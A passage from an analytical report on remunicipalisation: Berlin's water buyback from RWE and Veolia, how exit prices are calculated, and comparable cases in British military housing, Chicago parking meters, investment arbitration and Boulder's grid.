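The campaigners wanted the sale undone and opposed settling for better contracts. They also demanded that RWE and Veolia repay what they had received since 2002. A group of lawyers, the Arbeitskreis unabhängiger Juristen, supplied the legal argument. Berlin's constitution forbids the government to give guarantees without a law authorising them, and the lawyers argued that clause 23.7 was a profit guarantee that no law had authorised. Under German civil law, a contract that breaks a statutory prohibition is void. The lawyers argued that the whole contract was void, because the investors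 would never have bought without the guarantee.

One of the group, Olav Sydow, put the chance of winning in court at 99%, while admitting that such forecasts come close to prophecy. He also told the committee that the private shareholders had received almost €500 million more than the city since the sale, although the city owned the majority.

Parliament's research service rejected each step of the argument. In its view, clause 23.7 was one part of a large agreement and was not a guarantee in the constitutional sense. Even if it were, the rule governed relations between government and parliament, and an outside company was entitled to rely on a contract the government had signed. The parties had also agreed in writing that the rest of the contract would survive if one clause failed. The contract sent disputes to private arbitration, so the Senate might not be able to bring the case before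 an ordinary court.

Andreas Musil, a law professor at Potsdam, was the independent expert closest to the middle. He thought the Senate had probably acted unconstitutionally in 1999, but that this did not affect its contract with the investors and that politicians would have to solve the resulting problem.

One of the campaigners' own representatives pointed out a further weakness in their case. Jürgen Keßler, a professor of commercial law, told the committee that a void contract would normally require each side to return what it had received. But German courts do not require this for agreements that set up a company, because nobody can work out afterwards who gave what to whom. They treat the company as valid for the past and allow either side to leave without notice. Sudhof added that RWE would not have had to write off its original purchase price even if the contract were void.

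Winning in court would therefore probably not have given Berlin the shares for free. It might still have helped the city negotiate a lower price, because Berlin could have threatened to leave the contracts immediately. The Senate never tested this. In June 2012 it said that it considered the contracts valid and did not intend to challenge them.

In June 2011 Transparency International and Berlin's consumer association also complained to the European Commission that clause 23.7 was illegal state aid because it relieved the investors of business risk. The Commission was still examining the complaint when the committee finished its work.

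The coalition decided the matter on cost. The SPD's spokesman, Nikolaus Karsten, said all that mattered was which route would leave Berlin better off in the end, and he judged that a purchase would. In their dissenting report, the Greens accused the SPD and CDU of repeatedly voting down requests for further expert opinions, and pointed out that no senator had attended any of the sixteen sessions. They had a point about the timing, because the Senate signed the purchase contract with RWE in July 2012, before the committee had received the research service's second opinion, which addressed whether the arrangement was democratic enough to be constitutional.

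### How the cartel office lowered the price

While the lawyers argued about clause 23.7, the city had found a possible way around it. The clause applied when a constitutional court annulled the pricing rule, but it did not mention a federal authority finding the prices themselves abusive. In 2010 the federal cartel office began investigating Berlin's water prices, partly at the suggestion of the Senate's own economics department. Lederer told the committee that the gap in clause 23.7 was the real reason for starting the case.

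The cartel office collected data from 38 large German cities and six smaller suppliers near Berlin. It chose Hamburg, Munich and Cologne as the fairest comparison, and found Berlin's prices far higher. The water company offered several justifications, but the only significant one the office accepted was the heavy investment needed after reunification. The office reduced its estimate of the overcharge to account for this. It rejected the argument that falling consumption had pushed up the cost per litre, because consumption was falling in the other cities too. Its officials attributed Berlin's high prices to imputed costs, a category that included the investors' return.

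In June 2012 the Bundeskartellamt ordered the company to cut its drinking water revenue to 18% below the 2011 level in 2012, and to an average of 17% below it in the following three years. It put the total reduction at about €254 million (Bundeskartellamt 2012). RWE signed its sale contract six weeks after the order.

The order reduced the value of the shares because a buyer pays for future profits, and the company now faced several years of lower revenue. In its reply to a written question by Claus-Brunner, a Pirate deputy (*Unternehmenswert beim Rückkauf der BWB*, 2014), the Senate said that the negotiators had allowed for the possibility that the cartel office would win. It added that RWE's shares would have been worth more than €618 million without the order, but did not say how much more. The Senate had an interest in making the deal look good, but its claim is plausible, since RWE could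 hardly have asked for a price based on revenue that a federal authority had just forbidden.

The lower share price saved Berlin less than it seems, however, because the business would also earn less, and the city needed those earnings to repay the purchase. The manoeuvre also carried a legal risk. RWE and Veolia argued that Berlin owed them compensation for the lost revenue because it had brought in the federal office when the state's own cartel authority should have handled the case. Sudhof estimated that this claim alone could reach €280 million.

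The city's position was also odd, because its majority-owned water company fought the order in court while the Senate was using the order to bargain. The company was still fighting it when Berlin became the sole owner. In February 2014 the Bundeskartellamt reported that the higher regional court in Düsseldorf had dismissed the company's appeal. The company and the Bundeskartellamt settled three months later, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Measures to lower water prices in Berlin extended for three more years* (2014). The company extended the price cuts to 2018, and the Bundeskartellamt, which valued the extension at a further €185 million, gave up its demand for refunds for 2009 to 2011.

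### Two purchases

RWE was the easier seller because it had already decided to leave the water business. It described the sale as an important step in its programme of asset sales. The parties signed the contract on 18 July 2012, parliament approved it on 25 October, and the sale took effect retroactively from 1 January.

Higher figures are sometimes given for RWE's share, possibly because the deal also included two loans RWE had made to the joint company. But RWE's announcement gives €618 million as the total for the shares and the loans, so adding the loans to that figure would count them twice.

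The coalition argued that the profits from RWE's share would more than cover the cost of borrowing to buy it. In 2011 the profits paid out on the share came to about 10% of the purchase price. Karsten expected a twenty-year bank loan to cost 2.6% a year. With another 2% for repayment, the annual cost would be 4.6%, and the city could use part of the difference to lower water prices. The comparison was fair but incomplete, because the 10% came from prices that the cartel office had just called excessive, and any price cut would reduce it.

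Sudhof also told deputies that refusing the deal could leave Berlin facing the investors in arbitration, where she thought its prospects were poor. The investors already had two cases under way against the city, worth €340 million and €60 million, and a third was likely over the cartel order. She put RWE's part of the three claims at about €335 million, more than half the purchase price. The purchase contract took account of the largest case. Sudhof was defending a deal that her own department had negotiated. The opposition complained that the Senate had not explained how it arrived at the price, and the Greens considered it far too high.

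The first purchase gave Berlin a financial interest of about 75% in its water company, but the city still needed Veolia's agreement on matters that the joint company decided. Berlin had only taken RWE's place beside Veolia in that company, and the framework contract and clause 23.7 stayed in force. Karsten called the purchase a first step and admitted that the second was not yet clear, because Veolia, unlike RWE, had not decided to leave.

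Veolia eventually sold under a contract dated 2 December 2013. The price of €590 million follows from the combined figure of €1,208 million in the Senat von Berlin's *Abschluss eines Unternehmensvertrags zwischen dem Land Berlin und den Berliner Wasserbetrieben* (2020), an agreement on the water company's goals for the following decade. Berlin paid less for the shares than it had received for them in 1999, but by then the investors had collected more than a decade of profits.

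The campaigners were torn between relief and suspicion. They had seen the RWE deal as a continuation of the old contracts under a new owner. Before parliament voted on the final purchase, an activist quoted in the European Water Movement's *Berlin Water back in Public Hands* said that it could become a big step towards managing water for public welfare. The movement also wanted citizens to help run the company through a "Berlin Water Council".

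### Who repays the debt

The Senate designed the financing to keep the cost off the state budget. Under the 2020 agreement, the water company refinances the whole €1,208 million itself, with a loan from the Investitionsbank Berlin, the state's development bank.

The most recent figures come from the Senate's reply to *Transparenz und Zusammensetzung der Wassergebühren der Berliner Wasserbetriebe* (2026), a written question from the opposition deputy Brinker. On 31 March 2026 the company still owed €781 million from the purchases, almost two-thirds of what the city had paid. It spends about €60 million a year on the loan, as the following selection from its repayment plan shows.

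| Year | Interest (€ million) | Repayment (€ million) | Total (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 26.3 | 33.7 | 60.0 |
| 2022 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 44.2 |
| 2026 | 20.5 | 39.5 | 60.0 |
| 2030 | 16.4 | 43.6 | 60.0 |
| 2035 | 10.7 | 49.3 | 60.0 |

The interest for 2026 works out at about 2.6% of the debt, the rate Karsten had predicted. The published plan stops in 2035 because the deputy asked about the years up to then. If the company keeps to the plan, roughly €340 million of the debt will remain in 2035, 22 years after the second purchase.

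Customers provide the money that repays the loan, although the company told the Senate that the cost of the loan does not enter its charges, directly or indirectly. The loan does not appear in the calculation of the charges, but the company repays it from its surplus. By the company's own account, that surplus arises mainly because the charges include imputed costs that are higher than its actual ones. In 2024, for example, it charged customers for depreciation at current replacement prices, which was €162 million more than depreciation at the original cost. The same kind of pricing rule once provided the investors' return.

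Between 2018 and 2024 the company serviced the loan and also paid the city between €58 million and €190 million in profit each year. These payments don't show how prices or service changed after the purchase.

### What outlasted the purchase

Berlin paid much more than Paris to leave, but it avoided most of the practical trouble that Paris had. It bought shares in a holding company, so the organisation that pumped the water and sent out the bills stayed the same. The city did not have to negotiate a staff transfer or arrange a handover of billing software, because the staff and software remained in a company it already half owned.

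Buying the company back did not restore its workforce. The Senate wrote in 2020 that the company had cut staff heavily since 1999 and hired only occasionally until 2015, which left it with a high average age and a "missing" generation. The investors were not solely responsible, because the cuts continued into the first years after part-private management ended. In 2020 the company was about to start a large investment programme that needed the missing employees.

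Some of the management also stayed. Frank Bruckmann was the water company's finance director when RWE and Veolia were still shareholders, and a recent event programme from the Kompetenzzentrum Wasser Berlin, a water research centre, lists him as the representative of the Berlin water holding. This kept experience in the company, which remained a public-law institution. Campaigners had wanted the city to make a more complete break by turning it into a municipal department with a role for citizens.

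Berlin did not formally end the framework contract until almost three years after the last private shareholder had sold. The Senate explained in reply to Kosche's *Vergleichsvereinbarung zwischen Berlin und Veolia zum Kompetenzzentrum Wasser* (2016) that it first had to reach a settlement with Veolia over funding for the same research centre. In 1999 Vivendi had promised to provide DM 10 million (€5.1 million) a year for the centre until the end of 2009, but the centre did not open until December 2001 and Veolia never met the commitment in full. In the settlement, Veolia agreed to pay €12.4 million, reserved for the centre's work, and gave up its shares in the centre for their face value of €16,300.

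All parties signed the completion record on 1 September 2016. The next day, in reply to Green deputy Kosche's *Sind die alten Wasser-Geheimverträge endlich aufgehoben?* (2016), the Senate said the framework contract was now due to be cancelled. The parties to the cancellation would be two Senate departments and the water holding, which the city owned, so Berlin would be on both sides.

The city has since made two larger purchases, both from Vattenfall, the Swedish state-owned energy company. It bought the electricity grid in 2021 for about €2.1 billion and the district heating business in 2024 for about €1.4 billion. Together they cost almost three times as much as the water shares.

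## What decides the price of leaving a contract early?

Berlin paid about €1.2 billion for the private shares in its water company, while Paris, which had waited for its leases to run out, paid €17.6 million for its meters. Most of the gap comes from the years of profit that Berlin's investors still expected.

### The parts of the price

The cost of leaving a contract has up to four parts, and expiry removes only some of them.

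| Part of the cost | Leaving early | Leaving at expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Profit the provider still expects | Usually the largest part | Nothing |
| Undepreciated investments (costs the provider has not yet written off) | Large if the provider has invested recently | Little or nothing if the contract spread the cost over its term |
| Separating systems and staff | Depends on how far the provider has merged the service with its other business | Much the same |
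| Legal costs | High if the two sides dispute the exit or the price | Usually lower |

The first two parts overlap. A company that builds a treatment plant expects to recover the cost from users, so some of its future income repays that cost. A public body that paid for all of that income and also for the undepreciated plant would pay for the plant twice. When a public body buys shares, a single price normally covers both.

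A company's expected profit has to be valued in today's money, because money due later is worth less than money today. The discount rate measures how much less for each year of delay. Suppose a company has an assured profit of €100 million a year and the discount rate is 7%. The payment due in one year is worth €93.5 million today, and the one due in fifteen years is worth €36.2 million. All the remaining payments together are worth about €911 million today if the contract has fifteen years left, and about €410 million if it has five. For a yearly profit A, a discount rate r and n remaining years, the value today is A × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r.

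So waiting ten years would cut the price by more than half, but it would not necessarily save money, because the company would collect another €1 billion from users or taxpayers in the meantime. At a 7% rate, the two choices cost the same in present value. Buying early is worthwhile if the public body can run the service more cheaply, needs the control, or can borrow at a lower rate than the company uses. If it borrows at 3%, for example, the same fifteen years of profit are worth €1,194 million to it, though it also bears the risk that the profit is never earned.

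A lower expected profit lowers the price, as it did in Berlin after the cartel office's order. If a regulator's order cuts the profit in the example by 30%, the value with fifteen years left falls from €911 million to about €638 million. A guarantee raises the price because it protects the profit and justifies a lower discount rate.

The next table gives the value of €100 million a year for different terms and rates. The two longest terms are the years left on Chicago's parking meter lease at its start and in 2026.

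| Years left | At 7% (€ million) | At 10% (€ million) | At 14% (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 410 | 379 | 343 |
| 15 | 911 | 761 | 614 |
| 57 | 1,398 | 996 | 714 |
| 75 | 1,420 | 999 | 714 |

The price of leaving a very long contract hardly falls as the years pass. At a 7% discount rate, it falls by less than 2% over the first eighteen years of a 75-year contract. If profits grow in that time, the price rises.

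### Buying back Britain's military housing

In 1996 the Ministry of Defence sold most of its housing for service families in England and Wales to a company called Annington for £1,662 million, according to the National Audit Office's *The Sale of the Married Quarters Estate* (1997). The ministry rented about 55,000 of the homes back on 200-year leases. For the first 25 years it paid 58% less than the market rent, partly because it remained responsible for maintenance. It also had to keep handing homes back to Annington, which could sell them.

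The ministry paid £5.99 billion to buy back the 36,347 homes it was still renting, completing the deal on 9 January 2025. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, gives the fullest account of the purchase in *The repurchase of the service family accommodation estate* (2026). The sale and repurchase prices are hard to compare directly because they cover different numbers of homes and are 28 years apart. Per home and in 2024 prices, the ministry sold for roughly £56,000 and bought back for about £165,000.

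In its press release, the government called this "excellent value for money" and compared the price with the £10.1 billion the homes would be worth without leases. That comparison makes the deal look better than it was, because Annington could not sell the homes empty while the ministry had the right to occupy them. Annington owned a claim to future rent and to the homes the ministry would hand back. Its own estimate of the estate's market value, £1 billion above the final price, is a better comparison, though as the seller it had good reason to aim high.

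The ministry was paying about £230 million a year in rent. At a 7% discount rate, that rent, paid forever, would be worth only £3.3 billion. The higher price makes sense partly because rents were likely to rise and partly because the ministry had agreed to return 375 homes a year indefinitely. It valued the homes it would avoid returning in the first ten years at £1.3 billion.

In 2019, the ministry still did not consider buying back the estate realistic. Two disputes changed that by making Annington's future income smaller or less certain. The first was over the rent review due after 25 years. Annington initially estimated the new rent at about £150 million a year more than the ministry did, so they went to arbitration before a retired judge and two surveyors. After the panel had decided twelve of the reviews, the two sides settled on an average discount of 49.6%, close to the 51% that the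 ministry's advisers thought most likely. The settlement still raised the rent by about £36 million a year.

The second dispute concerned enfranchisement, a statutory right that lets certain tenants buy the property they rent without the owner's consent. The ministry claimed eight homes as test cases, starting the day after the rent settlement. It moved quickly because Annington's main investor, the private equity firm Terra Firma, might otherwise have sold its interest to a tougher negotiator. Terra Firma postponed a sale because of the claims. In May 2023 the High Court upheld the ministry's right to buy, and Annington then cut its valuation of the estate by £500 million, or 7%.

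Terra Firma approached the ministry in 2024 with an offer to sell. The final price was £600 million above the ministry's first offer, but the National Audit Office confirmed that it was within the range agreed with the Treasury. The ministry estimated that buying the whole estate would cost £5.9 billion over the long term in present value, compared with £7.2 billion to £7.7 billion for claiming the homes one by one through the courts and £10.1 billion for continuing to rent.

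Legal costs went well over budget but were small compared with these sums. The ministry budgeted £6 million for outside advisers on the rent review, but had spent £13.7 million by March 2021, when it needed approval for another £6.3 million. It calculated that each percentage point of rent discount was worth £126 million over the following thirty years. Separating the two organisations was also comparatively easy, because the ministry had never stopped maintaining the homes.

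A good exit price did not make up for the ministry's loss on the original sale. The National Audit Office estimates that by 2024 the ministry was £14.5 billion worse off, in 2024 prices, than if it had kept the homes. The Defence Secretary had earlier put the loss at nearly £8 billion in a statement to the UK Parliament, *Developments in Military Housing* (2024). The National Audit Office's estimate includes the £6 billion repurchase price, which may explain most of the difference.

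### Chicago's parking meters

Chicago had a chance to buy back its parking meters in 2026 but decided it could not afford them. In December 2008, the city had leased about 36,000 meters to a private company for 75 years in exchange for a single payment of $1.157 billion. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *An Analysis of the Lease of the City's Parking Meters* (2009), the city council approved the lease 40 to 5, two days after the mayor's administration revealed its terms.

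The inspector general estimated that the meters would have been worth about $2.13 billion to the city if it had kept them and raised the charges by the same amount. On that estimate, the city sold the revenue for $974 million too little. William Blair, the investment bank that had advised the city on the lease, replied within a month in *Chicago Metered Parking System* (2009). It argued that the inspector general had left out about $9 million a year in running and equipment costs and had used far too low a discount rate.

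Most of the disagreement came from the discount rate. The inspector general used 7.06%, the rate for very low-risk projects in a study from the Australian state of Victoria. The bank William Blair pointed out that the same study put parking in a riskier category, at 8.26%, and argued that the lease's size and risks justified 10.4%. Its own valuation used 10% to 14%, because street parking could change a great deal in 75 years. At those rates, in the inspector general's middle scenario for revenue, the meters were worth between $678 million and $1.111 billion to the city, less than it had received.

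The bank was defending its own advice, but its objections to the inspector general's method have some merit. It also admitted that there is no generally accepted way to choose the rate for a city. *Reality Check on Chicago*, from the Reason Foundation, a think tank that favours privatisation, added that the inspector general's scenarios ranged from $1.16 billion to $4.25 billion. At the bottom of that range, the city got a fair price. The invented example is also sensitive to the rate, since 75 years of profit are worth twice as much at 7% as at 14%.

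The investors, Morgan Stanley, Allianz Capital Partners and Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, did well. The meters brought in $2.2 billion from 2009 to 2025, according to WTTW News' *Chicago's Parking Meters Have Been Sold, Again. Here's What to Know* (2026). That was about $1 billion more than the investors had paid the city, before subtracting running costs. They put the company up for sale in 2024.

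The city made the highest offer, $3.2 billion, but Mayor Brandon Johnson announced in January 2026 that it would not go ahead because the price was "far too high". According to a later memo from the mayor to the council, described in WTTW News' *Proposed Sale of Parking Meters Stalls Amid Widespread Opposition* (2026), the city would probably have had to pledge its income from parking fines and garage taxes, as well as the meter revenue, to borrow at an acceptable interest rate. If the meters earned too little to repay the debt, the city would have had to cover the shortfall with money for other services.

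The concern was reasonable. The meters earned almost $161 million in 2024, according to the Illinois Policy Institute's *Vallas*, an opinion piece that urges the city to sue. At 5%, interest alone on $3.2 billion would have been $160 million a year. Chicago also had more than $10.5 billion of debt backed by property and sales taxes, and owed its pension funds $36.4 billion. With those debts, the city could not rely on borrowing more cheaply than a company, as public bodies often can.

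On 29 September 2026 the council voted 46 to 3 to let the investment firm Stonepeak buy the company for $2.53 billion instead. The original lease required the council's consent to any sale, and the city used this to obtain $75 million and a 5% share of future profits. The city expects that share to bring in $376.2 million over the remaining 57 years. Paid in equal yearly amounts, that would be worth about $92 million today at a 7% discount rate, and less if most of it came late.

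Stonepeak is paying more than twice what the city received in 2008, for a lease with eighteen fewer years to run. The price also reflects inflation and higher meter charges, so it doesn't prove that the inspector general was right. But Chicago gained little bargaining power as time passed, and unlike the British ministry, it had no court ruling that reduced what the investors could expect.

### When a tribunal sets the price

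If a government takes a service back without agreeing on a price, a court or tribunal may set one. Foreign investors can often use an investment treaty, in which two states promise to treat each other's investors fairly and not to seize their property without compensation. Many treaties let the investor take a claim directly to international arbitrators, who generally try to put the investor in the financial position it would be in without the breach.

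The first concerned Aguas Argentinas, which held the water concession for Buenos Aires and served almost eight million people. Its shareholders included the French groups Suez and Vivendi. In early 2002, during Argentina's financial crisis, the government refused to raise the company's charges as its contract provided, according to Compass Lexecon (2015), the consultancy that supplied the investors' experts. The investors said they eventually lost their entire investment.

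In April 2015 the arbitrators unanimously awarded the investors $405 million. The IISD's *Tribunal largely adopts independent expert's damages findings in USD 405 million award* (2015) explains that Argentina had broken its duty of "fair and equitable treatment", and that the tribunal based most of its calculation on an independent expert's work. Argentina asked for the award to be annulled and challenged the assessment of damages. El Cronista's *Ciadi condena a la Argentina a pagar US$ 380 millones* reported that a review committee rejected the request after almost two years.

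The second case began in Dar es Salaam, where the company City Water had leased the service from the public water authority. Relations broke down within two years. According to the law article *Causation, Morality and Quantum*, the Tanzanian authorities repudiated the lease, occupied City Water's premises, took over its management and deported its senior managers between 13 May and 1 June 2005. Biwater Gauff, City Water's main foreign investor, claimed $19 million to $20 million under the treaty between Tanzania and the United Kingdom.

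All the arbitrators agreed that this was an illegal expropriation, but in July 2008 they awarded no damages (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Biwater Tanzania arbitration*). The majority found that the seizure had not caused the company's losses, which came from earlier problems. The third arbitrator thought the seizure had caused harm, but to a business that no longer had any monetary value.

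Tanzania's conduct was harsher than Argentina's, but it paid no damages because City Water had no profit left to lose. In Buenos Aires, the contract provided for higher charges, and the tribunal could estimate what the investors would have earned from them. In both cases, the legal breach made compensation possible and the value of the business determined the amount. The Argentine award was also for how the investors were treated during the concession, particularly over charges, so a government does not necessarily owe such sums whenever it takes a service back.

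Neither outcome is much help to a government that wants to leave a contract cheaply. Tanzania could not have known in 2005 how arbitrators would value City Water three years later, and a profitable company would have had a much stronger claim.

### Who should pay for a change of mind?

Supporters of high exit payments argue that the public benefits from them when it signs the contract. A company that might lose its contract without compensation will want a higher return, or will not invest at all. In the invented example, if that risk raised the discount rate from 7% to 10%, a bidder would pay €761 million for fifteen years of profit instead of €911 million, so the public body would receive €150 million less at the start. The arithmetic is correct, but neither the Chicago nor the British evidence measures how much more providers charge when they have less protection.

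Fairness is also an argument for compensation. Chicago took $1.157 billion for its meter revenue and spent or set aside the money. Reclaiming the meters for nothing would have given it both the money and the meters. Scott Waguespack, an alderman who voted against the lease in 2008, nevertheless supported the sale to Stonepeak. "We signed a contract in '08," he told the council, and asked what kind of government would stop honouring its contracts (Talamonti (2026), in *Chicago council approves parking meter sale*).

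But the people who sign a contract receive the money, while later voters are bound by the terms. Chicago's council had two days to consider a 75-year lease. In Britain, the ministry's analysis in the 1990s found that keeping the homes would be better value than selling them. Its accounting officer, the official responsible for its spending, asked ministers to consider this carefully. They sold the homes anyway, and several later governments paid rent before one bought them back.

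Long contracts can also make ordinary policy expensive. Chicago has to compensate the meter company when it removes meters or takes them out of use, and when drivers with disabled permits park at them. This cost the city $7.6 million in 2024, according to WTTW News. In 2025 the council agreed to pay another $25.2 million for spaces taken out of service during the pandemic. *Sale of the Century* describes how the city's 99-year lease of a toll road, the Chicago Skyway, went further and restricted the expansion of nearby roads. Plaintiffs in a class action filed in 2009 argued that the meter lease gave up too much public control over transport. A judge dismissed the case, partly because the city had defended the lease.

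The case for compensation is strongest for money the provider has invested and not yet recovered, because few companies would invest without that protection. It is weaker for profits far in the future, especially if the public body sold the rights to them too cheaply. Buying those rights back at full market value would make the public body pay for its original mistake a second time. One compromise would be to repay the unrecovered investment plus a reasonable return, but no profit beyond that.

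In Chicago, the meter company's lease runs until about 2083, but by 2022 it had recovered its whole $1.16 billion and another $502.5 million, according to an audit cited in the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory on the City's Monitoring of Concessionaire MWBE Compliance* (2024). A rule based on unrecovered investment would probably have produced a much lower price than $2.53 billion, although recovering the money is not the same as earning a return on it. The city would have had to write such a rule into the lease in 2008, and bidders might have offered less as a result.

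## How long does taking a service back take, and how often does it fail?

Chicago dropped its plan to buy back its parking meters because of the price. Other public bodies have formally decided to take a service back and then spent years trying, and some have given up. The first international study of such decisions found that public bodies had completed only 54% of them, taking 1.25 years on average. The true completion rate is probably higher, because the records have gaps. The average leaves out the preparation before a decision, so it understates how long the whole process takes.

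### Completion rates and delays

Albalate and colleagues used the Transnational Institute's 2017 list, which gives separate dates for a decision and for when the public body carried it out. They examined which of the 834 decisions public bodies had completed by mid-2017, and how many years those had taken. The 2019 working paper gives the full results. *Are we there yet?* (Albalate, Bel and Reeves, 2022), the journal version, uses the same 834 decisions and has the same overall completion rate, according to their summary in the KBS Research Bulletin (2021), published by the University of Limerick's business school.

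The working paper gives these figures for each sector:

| Service | Decisions | Completed | Average delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 310 | 89% | 1.57 |
| Health | 37 | 76% | 0.52 |
| Education | 11 | 64% | 0.75 |
| Transport | 38 | 55% | 1.26 |
| Waste | 29 | 46% | 0.93 |
| Other local services | 140 | 45% | 0.70 |
| Water | 269 | 17% | 1.14 |

Most completed decisions took two years or less, and the longest took eight. Energy greatly raises the overall completion rate. In other sectors, public bodies had completed only about a third of their decisions.

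The delay also depended on how the contract ended. It averaged 1.38 years when the contract expired, but only about half a year when the public body terminated the contract or the provider left. Once a provider has gone, somebody has to run the service, so the public body has to act quickly. A council that votes against renewal has to wait for the contract to end, so part of its delay reflects how early it voted. In Paris, the thirteen months between the vote and the handover were the time remaining on the leases.

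Expiry is the most common route on the list, but German energy accounts for more than 64% of expiries. That leaves at most about 150 elsewhere, compared with 132 terminations, two-thirds of them in water.

### Which decisions were more likely to succeed

The raw rates mix several influences. For example, at least 270 of the 346 German decisions concern energy, so a high rate for energy could reflect a high rate for Germany. To separate such influences, Albalate and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of completion when the other factors in the model stay the same. The odds are the chance of completion divided by the chance of non-completion. An odds ratio of 0.50 means that a factor halves the odds, which would lower a 50% chance of completion to about 33%.

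That ratio is for network services, which depend on fixed infrastructure such as pipes and cables. A low figure was expected, because changing operators means negotiating over equipment that has no other use. Completed decisions in these sectors also took about 70% to 90% longer than those in other sectors, other things being equal.

But the network category combines water, which has the lowest completion rate, with energy, which has the highest. From the sector figures, public bodies had completed about 56% of decisions on network services and 52% of the rest. Network services do worse only once the model adjusts for other factors, of which Germany is probably the most important. The difference between water and energy is clearer, since the odds of completion for water were less than a tenth of those for energy even after adjusting for the countries with the most cases.

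For personal services, such as health, education and school catering, the odds were 3.4 times those for technical services. That would raise a 50% chance to 77%. Albalate and colleagues suggest that politicians hold stronger ideological views about personal services and therefore push harder to take them back, but they do not test this explanation. The difference could also arise because a service such as home help has much less equipment to transfer than a waterworks.

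The largest differences were between legal traditions. The study groups countries by whether their legal systems have German, French, British or Scandinavian origins. The odds of completion in the British group were 0.025 times those in the German group, and in the French group 0.044 times. A decision with an 80% chance of completion in a German-tradition country would have about a 9% chance in a British-tradition country and a 15% chance in a French-tradition one.

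The paper presents this as support for the traditional view that German administration is effective, but the large number of energy cases may explain much of it. In the model that treats Germany as a separate country, Germany's odds are about seven times those of countries outside the four with the most cases before adjusting for each sector, and 2.3 times after. The models that compare legal traditions don't adjust for each sector and distinguish only between personal and technical services.

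Completed decisions also took about twice as long in countries with a French legal tradition as in those with a German one. Countries with a Scandinavian tradition were slower too according to the working paper's text, but faster according to its table of results. General measures of government effectiveness and regulatory burden had no consistent effect on whether decisions were completed or how long they took.

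If public bodies learned from one another, later decisions should have gone better. The completion rate rose from 31% for decisions made before 2009 to 59% for those made from 2009 onwards, but the delays didn't get shorter. The working paper is inconsistent about whether this shows learning. In one passage the higher rate is treated as evidence of learning, but according to the abstract there was none. Learning is no longer among the five hypotheses listed in the bulletin's summary of the published version.

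### Gaps in the records

Decisions made in 2016 had little time to be completed by mid-2017, so Albalate and colleagues repeated the analysis without the most recent decisions, and the main results held. The oldest decisions had the most time but have the lowest completion rate, so lack of time cannot explain the overall pattern. More likely, the list is missing completion dates for many older cases. The study used the list's information on timing to identify unfinished decisions, so it may have counted decisions with no completion date as never carried out.

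The figure for water is especially doubtful because it implies that public bodies completed only about 46 decisions on water worldwide between 2000 and 2017. France Eau Publique's *Manifeste pour une eau durable* (2020) names about a dozen French authorities that took over water or sewerage services between 2001 and 2018. It also reports that the share of the French population with publicly run water rose from 28% in 2001 to about 40% in 2016, a difference of nearly eight million people. France Eau Publique is a network of public operators that promotes public management, but it calculated these shares from national data.

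The figure for terminated contracts is also hard to believe. By the study's count, public bodies had completed only 28% of the takebacks that began with a termination. People still need water after a contract ends, so it is unlikely that more than two-thirds of these public bodies ended a contract and then failed to take over the service.

In the list's 2022 edition, by contrast, public bodies had so far carried out all but 35 of 1,023 returns. That edition may have left out abandoned plans, so 35 is not a reliable count of failures either. The 54% is best understood as the share of decisions with a recorded completion. The true failure rate is unknown, and the list may omit attempts that ended before any formal decision.

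The results also apply mainly to Europe and the Americas. Albalate and colleagues warn in the published article that the list covers Africa and Asia less well.

### Work before the decision

The study measures delay from the decision, but much of the work comes earlier. Paris commissioned studies on leaving its leases about two years before the council voted. Cadevall (2024), in slides on what made one municipalisation possible, lists a budget of €500,000 a year for staff and outside work, a large team drawn from many municipal departments, and years to learn about the service, obtain information and complete the legal procedure. The mayor had also issued a decree assigning officials to end the contract and define the new form of management. A public body that did all this before its formal vote could appear in the data to have finished in a few months.

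Christophe Lime, president of the public operators' network France Eau Publique, nevertheless told a French parliamentary inquiry under oath that moving from a private contract to public management is "very simple", because the public operator has to take on all the staff and so loses no skills (Assemblée nationale's *Commission d'enquête relative à la mainmise sur la ressource en eau* (2021)). That may be true where the company's employees work only for one town, but in Paris many of the specialists stayed with the companies.

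### Boulder's ten years

Boulder, Colorado, spent a decade and $28.75 million trying to acquire its electricity grid from Xcel Energy, an investor-owned utility. The city gave up before it knew the final price. It had wanted to create a municipal utility mainly to reduce its carbon emissions.

In August 2010, Boulder's city council decided not to ask voters to renew Xcel's franchise, the agreement under which the company served the city. The franchise expired at the end of that year. This helped Boulder much less than the end of the leases helped Paris, because Xcel owned the poles, cables and substations and continued to supply the city without a franchise. To get the grid, Boulder had to either persuade Xcel to sell it or take it by condemnation, the American term for expropriation with compensation.

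Political support was narrow, according to *Muni 101*, a chronology by the local news site Boulder Beat. In 2011, 51.9% of voters authorised the city to form a utility and condemn Xcel's property, on conditions that included matching Xcel's rates at the time of the purchase and keeping the service reliable. An accompanying tax increase to pay for the preparations passed with 50.4%. Two years later, a much larger majority limited the debt for buying the grid to $214 million, adjusted for inflation.

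The main technical difficulty was that some of the equipment in Boulder also served Xcel's customers outside the city. In 2013, the Colorado Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator, ruled that it would decide what the city could acquire, and that Boulder would have to pay for any replacement equipment Xcel needed to serve those customers. Boulder filed for condemnation in 2014 anyway, but in January 2015 a court held that it had to complete the regulator's process first. That November, the regulator ruled that the city could not take equipment serving outside customers and that Xcel did not have to share it.

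Boulder therefore had to plan how to divide one working grid into two. The regulator gave conditional approval in September 2017 and accepted a final list of assets outside the substations in October 2019. The city had also filed for condemnation again, but a court dismissed the petition in September 2019, and Boulder appealed and filed another in December. In 2019 it also raised its offer to Xcel from $68.5 million in April to $82 million in June and $94 million in November.

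The city had to pay for the preparations whether or not it ever got the grid. According to the City of Boulder's *Settlement Agreement* (2020), it had paid the company more than $3.6 million for the company's costs under one agreement and about $300,000 for work on substations. Boulder Beat's *Boulder ends 10-year municipalization effort as voters OK historic deal with Xcel* (2020) reported that in late 2020, city staff still expected to need at least two more years to produce a final estimate of the total cost. Voters would still have had to approve the purchase after that.

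Meanwhile, the original reason for buying the grid had weakened. In December 2018, Xcel announced that it would cut its carbon emissions by 80% from 2005 levels by 2030 and produce carbon-free electricity by 2050. Its president, Alice Jackson, attributed the shift partly to cheaper renewable energy and partly to customers who wanted it (CPR News' *Boulder Ends Decade Long Pursuit Of City-Owned Power Utility* (2020)). Boulder's campaign may have contributed to customer demand, but its influence is hard to separate from the effect of cheaper renewables.

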